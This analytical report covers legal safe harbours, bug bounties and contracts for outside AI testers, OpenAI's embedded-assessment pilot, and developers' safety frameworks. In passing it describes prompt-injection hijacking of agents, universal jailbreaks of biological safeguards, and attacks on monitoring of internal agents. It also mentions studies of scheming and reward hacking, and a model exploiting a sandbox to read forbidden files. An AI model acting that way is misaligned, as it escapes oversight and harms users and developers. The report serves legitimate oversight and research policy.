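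Protection from bans is harder to write, because an automated enforcement system can't easily distinguish a red-teamer from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits that the developer trusts could approve accounts in advance, or the developer could give reasons for each suspension and let the researcher appeal. Advance approval suits a large planned study, but someone who discovers a flaw by accident can only appeal. Someone other than the staff who imposed the ban should decide the appeal, and there should be a deadline for the decision, since a researcher whose account stays closed for six months has lost the project even if the appeal succeeds.

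### From the 2024 proposal to a standard text

The 2024 proposal asked developers to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal, took the idea to US policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

The 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting added legal language that developers could copy. As Longpre and Appel describe it, a provider would not take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement. This spares researchers from having to prove their good intentions. Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, points to another of the proposal's recommendations, that governments favour systems open to outside evaluation when they buy AI.

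In January 2026 HackerOne turned the idea into a standard statement that its customers can adopt by changing a setting. HackerOne sells testing services, so it gains if more companies invite testers, but its statement is stronger than what some developers had written themselves. The table compares HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with the May 2026 policy for Anthropic's public security bounty.

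| Term | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's security bounty |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered conduct** | Good-faith testing for flaws, vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes | Research into flaws in infrastructure and code; model answers and jailbreaks are out of scope |
| **Covered systems** | AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls | Anthropic's own systems |
| **Who judges good faith** | Not specified in the statement | Anthropic, "in our sole determination" |
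| **Legal action** | No lawsuit or report to the authorities, even for bypassing technical protections | No legal action, subject to Anthropic's own legal obligations |
| **Bans** | A limited exemption from terms that would interfere with the research | No promise |
| **Appeal** | None | None |

HackerOne's statement covers copyright law in its wording on technical protections, and contract law in its exemption from the terms. A company that adopts it also agrees to make known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. The exemption removes the usual reason for a ban, but the company doesn't promise to restore an account that an automated system has closed. The technical safe harbour, half of the 2024 proposal, has made the least progress.

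### What three developers offer

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers, yet invites people to report jailbreaks by email. A researcher can therefore send Anthropic a jailbreak without knowing whether the safe harbour protects the testing that produced it. HackerOne's record of the security bounty leaves the AI safe harbour field blank. This doesn't prove that Anthropic refused the protection, but researchers can't rely on it when the company hasn't announced it.

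On its security page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith research but does not promise to refrain from suing or banning researchers. The page refers readers to separate bounty rules, which researchers should read before testing because the welcome does not authorise them to test.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) presents it as a way for academics, journalists and security researchers to report problems through the product's feedback buttons. The exception could help a researcher argue against a ban, but it is less definite than a commitment not to ban them.

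### Security bugs and harmful answers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws and usually gives them some permission to test. Both apply only within the bounty's scope, and most public bounties exclude the flaws that AI red-teamers look for.

Companies distinguish between security bugs and harmful model behaviour. A security bug gives someone access they shouldn't have, for instance to another customer's files. A jailbreak usually gives a user a forbidden answer in their own session. Some attacks involve both, as when an attacker manipulates an AI agent into forwarding its owner's private messages by hiding an instruction in an email.

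Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty. The harm is hard to measure when a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first person to report one gets paid. Finally, a model may have endless possible jailbreaks, so Google might never fix them all. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify leaving testers without legal protection, which would cost much less. Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty, according to SecurityWeek, though it does pay for attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information.

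OpenAI runs separate programmes for different flaws. Its security bounty pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its public safety bounty, opened in March, covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions (OpenAI, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500. This programme also excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones through private campaigns.

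The safety bounty accepts an attack that hijacks another person's agent only if it works at least half the time. This saves staff a lot of work, because five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing an attack with a 50% success rate at least once, while one that works 1% of the time could take about 300. But the rule also excludes some serious flaws. A hidden instruction that hijacks only 5% of agents would affect 5,000 people if it reached 100,000. It would be better to weigh the success rate against the number of people exposed and the harm to each.

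Google says that in the first year of its bounty for generative AI, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, and that about one report in six led its product teams to make a change. That is about $360 per report, or a little over $2,000 for each one that led to a change. By the time Google launched its dedicated AI bounty, the total for AI products had passed $430,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The increase means that Google bought many more findings or paid more for each, but it doesn't measure how much safer its products became.

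### Two bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their biological safeguards. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the July 2026 announcement by OpenAI (2026), and the terms of an earlier round in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | The classifiers that protect its most advanced model | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models |
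| **Test** | A set of harmful biology questions, shared only with participants | A predefined biosafety challenge; in the earlier round, five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation |
| **Eligibility** | By application, through HackerOne | By application, giving name, affiliation and experience |
| **Top reward** | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000, raised from $25,000 |
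| **Lesser findings** | A sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| **Confidentiality** | Participants may reveal that they took part, but not the jailbreaks, even after a fix | A non-disclosure agreement; in the earlier round it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| **Results on the programme's page** | None | None |

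OpenAI offers more money, but Anthropic's page is clearer about practicalities. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of the live model and its classifiers, for authorised red-teaming only. This solves the problem of bans for the people it accepts. Researchers it turns away can still report a jailbreak, but they don't get this access.

Neither page gives figures for how many people have taken part, how many jailbreaks they found or how quickly the company fixed them. Anthropic did publish results from a public challenge it held with HackerOne in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The current programmes could publish similar figures every few months.

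Public contests are another way to test with permission. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest lets people without connections show what they can do, but the organiser still chooses the targets.

### Could a safe harbour protect bad actors?

Protection from lawsuits depends on conduct, so a criminal gains little by claiming to be a researcher. Someone who sells a jailbreak or uses stolen data has broken the rules and isn't protected. Criminals also don't usually wait for permission, so refusing to offer a safe harbour mostly deters people who care about the law.

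Exempting testers from account bans is more dangerous, because a would-be poisoner with an approved research account could keep asking questions long after an ordinary customer would have lost access. Developers can limit this risk by matching the protection to how dangerous the subject is. Someone studying political bias needs little vetting, while tests that could produce weapons instructions belong in a programme that checks identities and logs the work. For everyone else, the developer could still suspend an account immediately, as long as it reviewed the case promptly and restored the account if the research was genuine.

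### Do bounties buy silence?

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty terms require participants to get permission before disclosing a flaw, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic has good reason to keep the technique secret, but this restriction could stop a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. In its security policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to stop people from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. It should extend that promise to the jailbreak bounty, at least for private reports to developers that can fix the flaw.

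To earn a bounty from Google, researchers must give it reasonable time to fix the flaw, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Brown and Jaycox describe this position as "we buy bugs, not silence". That approach suits most flaws. For biological jailbreaks, a fair compromise would keep the prompts and answers secret but let participants publish that they succeeded, how long it took and whether the fix worked.

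In its public security bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them to disclose nothing until they receive its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who publishes without it after waiting a year could lose the safe harbour. This gives Anthropic more control than "coordinate" suggests. An agreed publication deadline would solve this.

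### Can triage staff cope?

Bounties attract weak reports, and AI has made these much easier to write. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its open-source bounty amid similar problems (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Reports about models can be even harder to check than the software reports these programmes receive. Brown and Jaycox explain that when staff can't reproduce a bad answer, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake themselves, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts.

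Companies can ask for better evidence before they read a report in full. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and gives larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of its loyalty programme. Private programmes reduce the number of reports further, but they exclude many newcomers.

When a bounty programme receives more reports than staff can handle, the developer has a reason to limit payments but not legal protection, since a safe harbour doesn't oblige it to reward every report or answer it within a day. A developer with a small triage team could authorise good-faith testing of all its models, pay only for the flaws it most wants to find, and accept other reports through a structured form that requires the evidence staff need to reproduce the flaws.

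## Contracts, publication rights and the independence of testers

Invited testers have less reason than uninvited ones to fear bans and lawsuits because they have permission to test. To get it, they sign a contract that usually gives the developer some control over what they can tell others. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which show how that control works.

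### What the 2025 contract excerpts cover

The tester is a "Supplier" in two of the three excerpts and a "Researcher" in the third, which suggests that they come from at least two agreements. A tester who signs one can't assume that the terms of another apply.

The definition of confidential information is very broad. It covers anything about OpenAI's business, products or research that the tester learns while doing the work, as well as the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. The tester must keep all of this secret and use it only to do the work for OpenAI. The usual exceptions apply to information that is public, that the tester already had, or that the tester received from someone free to share it.

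Because the results are confidential, a tester who finds a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models can't warn those companies without OpenAI's permission. The terms are confidential too, so a tester could publish a report without being free to describe the restrictions they worked under.

Testers either keep the right to use their results for research and teaching or receive it back from OpenAI under a licence. They would need such a licence only if OpenAI owned the results, so OpenAI apparently owns them under some contracts.

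Testers may use the results only if the use is non-commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's written consent, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing before the tester shows it to anyone. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. However, the excerpts don't limit it to those two grounds or set a deadline for its answer, so a developer with these terms could block a report by never replying.

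OpenAI lists three reports that outsiders published after its review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on o1. Apollo's report was about scheming, so OpenAI does approve work on unflattering subjects. But readers can't tell from the list how many reports OpenAI refused or changed, because testers bound by these terms may not be free to say.

Some restrictions loosen once a model is public. Under the "Researcher" excerpt, a tester can publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Under the stricter "Supplier" excerpts, outputs of a released model no longer count as outputs of a "Non-Public Model", but the tester still needs written approval to publish.

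In both cases, confidentiality depends on which version the assessor tested. If an assessor tests a helpful-only model in June and OpenAI releases the standard version in July, the June results stay confidential because the public never got the helpful-only version. The assessor can repeat the tests on the released model, but its safeguards will hide much of what the June tests measured. The developer therefore keeps control of the most important results about dangerous abilities for the longest time.

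The "Researcher" excerpt ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, when few people may still be using the model. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, but it has no exception for a tester who wants to alert a government agency voluntarily.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different arrangement, used in early 2026 when several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This lets developers protect their secrets without having to approve the conclusions. A developer could still withhold facts that a conclusion depends on, so the tester also needs the right to say when a developer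 has done so.

### The September pledges and principles

By the summer of 2026, METR had carried out two short assessments inside developers' offices. In the first, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to GovAI. In the second, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

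In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

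The two pledges are similar, but GovAI notes that Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Both "employee-level" and "employee-like" are imprecise, because a recruiter and a senior researcher can open very different files. GovAI proposes a clearer standard. Assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. The developer would also have to grant requests for more information or give the assessor a specific reason for refusing.

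On 22 September OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin reports that the document relies on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should state its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines safety claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must also state what risk remains.

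Safety cases, from training to public release, are the broadest of the four areas. OpenAI wants several assessors to divide this work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

Assessors with grey-box access would test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in hacking and biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes.

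This is more demanding than testing a finished model, but it relies on documents that OpenAI is still learning to write. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six days later, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its work) continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Early assessors may therefore find it easier to show that a safety case is incomplete than that it is wrong.

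The principles would also give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, for the same reasons that apply to other flaws, and let them request redactions. Both terms are reasonable if they have limits. The time to fix needs an end date, or developers could use it to block publication. Redactions need stated grounds. GovAI recommends a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the assessor keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

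### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The dismissals matter for outside testing because assessors depend on employees willing to answer their questions.

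OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It told Fortune about a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied firing the three for warning about safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

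The connection with METR comes from Korbak, who says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang gives a different reason for her own dismissal, saying OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, which the company had let her do for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it had not finished.

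In a joint letter, the three deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also deny leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. An employer may have good reasons to keep a disciplinary case private, and an employee who handles an auditor's questions could still break the rules on confidential information. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which it chose for the embedded programme in November. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

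Clearer contracts could reduce this risk. The developer and the assessor could agree in writing what the contact person may share, keep a shared record of what that person hands over, and name someone who can approve doubtful cases within a day. In any later dispute, the contact person and their employer would then have evidence of whether those steps were followed.

### The November pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with the four organisations named earlier. The announcement includes protocols on scope, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the time allowed before publication. Details from Transluce, Apollo Research and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) show that the assessments differ considerably.

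| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| **Goodfire** | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
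| **Transluce** | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

Apollo's six people will spend about 100 person-weeks on the project if they work full-time, compared with three person-weeks for METR's March assessment at Anthropic. They will look for evidence on four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

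Transluce's access includes at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning traces, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can use some of its own tests and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for sensitive work, but a developer could misuse it to keep out a persistent critic. A developer could address this concern by giving the assessor written reasons for each rejection and letting it publish the number of rejections.

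Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides. GovAI points out that company-managed devices reduce the risk of data leaks. They may also make it harder for assessors to keep their notes and drafts private from the company they are assessing, so contracts should specify who can read those files.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirms it. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but when Apollo knows a damaging fact only from conversation and OpenAI won't confirm it, the public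 can learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### Whether the pilot keeps the promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because it comes from an organisation that agreed to take part. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the programme because OpenAI runs it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He takes this omission as a sign that the company may be retreating from that promise.

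Other critics focus on what assessors won't hear. NPR reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx, who had also complained that no assessor could read internal messages, argues that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. The rule will probably affect employees with criticisms most, since they would have to identify themselves to their employer first, which is harder to ask of them after the October dismissals.

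OpenAI says the access is already deep and will grow. According to Ahmad, it includes some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

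Starting with a limited pilot is sensible, because neither side has much experience of this work and a serious leak could end it. But the pilot meets the September pledge only if it leads to what Altman promised. OpenAI could make that easier to judge by setting a date for employee-like access and saying which employees it means. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot began, gives two further conditions. Assessors need enough resources, and their findings must influence the company's decisions. Neither condition is visibly met yet. If OpenAI followed GovAI's suggestion to publish which recommendations it will adopt and later report its progress, that would provide some evidence of whether the findings influence its decisions.

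### Money, jobs and future access

OpenAI pays its assessors directly, covers their model costs with API credits, or does both. Its rule that payment never depends on the results removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still have a reason to please it if they want to be hired again.

Suppose an assessor earns $200,000 per test and expects to do four tests for the same developer next year. If publishing a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, it would cost the assessor an expected 0.3 × $800,000 = $240,000, more than the fee for the test itself. These numbers are invented, but assessors have an incentive to withhold criticism whenever a developer can choose new assessors for each test. A contract for several tests, with payment due whatever the assessor reports, would weaken this incentive, as would a fund that several developers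 pay into and someone else distributes.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and office space. Refusing payment helps an assessor stay independent, but it still needs the developer's permission to test again. An organisation that exists to examine frontier models has a lot to lose if developers stop inviting it.

Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires assessors to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It can't address assessors' hope of future access,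 and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a deliberately absurd case. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of their father, who is also a potential investor in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. A good conflict-of-interest rule should catch such a case, whether or not one exists. Job offers are probably the most realistic part, because developers and assessors recruit from the same small group of specialists.

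Goodfire is an example of how close a tester and a developer can be. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work can make models safer without giving outsiders an independent judgement, and OpenAI would be clearer if it listed Goodfire's work separately from the other three assessments.

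Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, may not be enough. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reviewed evidence that advisers who disclose a conflict feel freer to give biased advice, and that the people they advise don't discount it enough. Their work is about personal advice, so the effect may be weaker for technical reports whose evidence readers can check, though readers of an embedded assessment often can't.

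Some conflicts therefore call for a prohibition. A reasonable contract would bar assessors from owning shares in the developer, from discussing jobs with it during the assessment, and from joining it for perhaps a year afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict what assessors can do after the work ends. GovAI recommends cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, which would mean keeping assessors from working for the developer's competitors. Protecting independence requires keeping them from working for the developer too. Some good researchers will refuse to do assessments under these terms, so the period shouldn't be longer than necessary.

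### Five questions about independence

An outside reader can judge most arrangements by asking five questions. The table applies them to the terms OpenAI described in 2025 and to the pilot, using mainly Transluce's and Apollo's accounts, which are the most detailed.

| Question | A good answer | OpenAI's terms in 2025 | The 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the question?** | The assessor, or both sides with free choice of the evidence | Assessors use their own methods on models that OpenAI supplies | Both sides agree on the scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
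| **Who pays?** | Someone other than the developer, or the developer on fixed terms | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines; never contingent on results | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| **Who can stop publication?** | Nobody, apart from narrow redactions and a fixed delay | OpenAI, by withholding written approval | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
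| **Is a refusal visible?** | Yes, with its effect on the conclusions | The terms themselves are confidential | Apollo and Transluce can both explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |
| **Who settles disputes?** | Someone independent of both sides | The published excerpts name nobody | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

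The pilot's publication terms are clearly better than the earlier ones. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI also announced the assessments in advance, so readers will notice if a report never appears. It is less clear what happens when an assessor rejects a requested redaction. Transluce lists redaction requests among the restrictions on its report, which suggests it expects to comply with most of them.

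The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious weakness. The main reason to embed assessors is that some dangers arise inside the company before release, and the ban keeps the public from learning what Transluce finds about those models. The board's committee will see the full findings, but the public report could be reassuring about every released model while the committee reads something alarming about an unreleased one. OpenAI could let assessors publish a general conclusion about unreleased models, such as whether they found a serious problem and whether it remains unresolved, without identifying the model or its abilities.

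OpenAI's influence over what gets examined is harder to judge. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. That run is the company's largest of its kind, so the choice doesn't look like an attempt to show METR something harmless. Transluce will see "select" internal evaluations, which gives OpenAI more room to choose ones that make it look good. If a developer had 200 evaluations and ten were badly flawed, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of the ten about 81% of the time, whereas a sample chosen by the developer might include none. GovAI suggests random sampling for training environments, and the same method would work for evaluations. The assessor would need only a complete list and the right to draw from it.

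A board committee is better placed to settle disputes than the managers whose work is under review, and Transluce can go to it directly, but the committee still belongs to the organisation being assessed. GovAI wants particularly serious concerns to go to a government body if the company's own procedures fail to resolve them. That would be slow and excessive for ordinary disagreements about a redaction. The two sides could instead name an outside expert at the start, show that person the disputed passage, and accept a decision within two weeks.

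## What developers' published frameworks promise and what the law adds

A developer's contract with an assessor is usually private and covers one job. Developers also publish frameworks describing how they intend to test all their models, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to base legal duties on these frameworks. Most frameworks still let the developer decide whether outsiders test a model.

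### The documents developers publish

Method papers, such as the one Ahmad and colleagues wrote for OpenAI in 2024, describe how a company does its red-teaming. Other companies can copy the method, but no company has promised to use it.

A safety framework sets out how a company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These documents are the first place to check whether outsiders will test a company's next model.

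Rules for assessors, such as OpenAI's May 2026 playbook and September 2026 principles, cover how outsiders should test models and what they may publish. They apply once a test has been arranged and don't guarantee that there will be one.

A system card reports what happened with one model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The card makes the finding public, but the developer chooses the rating and the wording. Outsiders have begun to review system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card named in its title with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent they are and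 how much of their content anyone can verify.

Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, each of which covers several models, including some unreleased ones, and argues that the overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An outside reviewer can therefore dispute one claim without rejecting the whole report. The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

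### What four developers promise

The table compares external-testing commitments in four safety frameworks. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its RSP between February and July 2026), so readers should check for a later version before relying on any column.

| | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) |
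|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent reviewers of its risk reports; outside evaluators of models "as appropriate" | Third parties, for dangerous abilities and for safeguards | Outside parties, including governments, where Google thinks it appropriate | Qualified experts who meet security standards, where appropriate |
| **When** | Review is mandatory for a "highly capable" model if the public report is significantly redacted, or if Anthropic's oversight trust asks | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | No fixed point | During a deeper assessment of a model that may have a dangerous ability |
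| **Access** | The risk report with few or no redactions; no promised access to the model | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| **What the developer publishes** | A redacted risk report every three to six months; reviewers publish their own comments | The scope of testing, results and reasons for release, for major releases | No promise to publish outsiders' results | Information about the model's abilities and limitations |
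| **Can a finding delay release?** | Yes, but the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide | Yes, but OpenAI's leadership decides | Yes, if Google's own reviewers then reject the safety case | Yes, if it reveals a risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce |

None of the four gives an outside tester a veto. This is reasonable because a tester could be wrong and would not be accountable for the effects of a delay. But a developer could promise to reply in writing to any serious finding before releasing the model, which would leave the decision with the company and make the tester harder to ignore.

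The companies also already do more than they promise in their frameworks. OpenAI has let assessors work inside its offices, and Microsoft is building a network of outside red-teamers. Neither programme is a commitment in the frameworks shown above, so either company could end its programme without breaking its framework.

#### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed commitment of the four, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. The policy guarantees a review of the risk report, but it doesn't guarantee reviewers access to a model to attack. Reviewers assess the report's reasoning, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk, and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information.

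In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, including red-teaming and bug bounties. The policy does not specify how much of the red-teaming outsiders must do. Anthropic also aims for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. That would strengthen the safeguards but would not replace outsiders' independent judgement.

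The bar for a mandatory review is very high. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The ability to help a novice build a biological weapon would not by itself trigger a review. The other trigger is a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Version 3.2 of the framework, in April, gave the trust this power and the right to approve reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

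Anthropic's independence rules bar both the reviewing organisation and its individual reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The rules also exclude teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. These conditions address several of the conflicts that affect paid assessors, but they would also rule out some of the organisations that know frontier models best.

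Anthropic's commitments on timing are weaker. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board considers the report, but doesn't yet require this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an outside review. METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the missing material affected its findings.

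The reviewer had deep access and published a substantive disagreement. But the review came out on 5 November, more than two months after the report, and Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. A review this late can't delay the models it covers, though it can improve the next risk report.

#### When Anthropic would delay a model

Anthropic's first framework contained a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes no equally firm promise for when it lacks such a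 lead.

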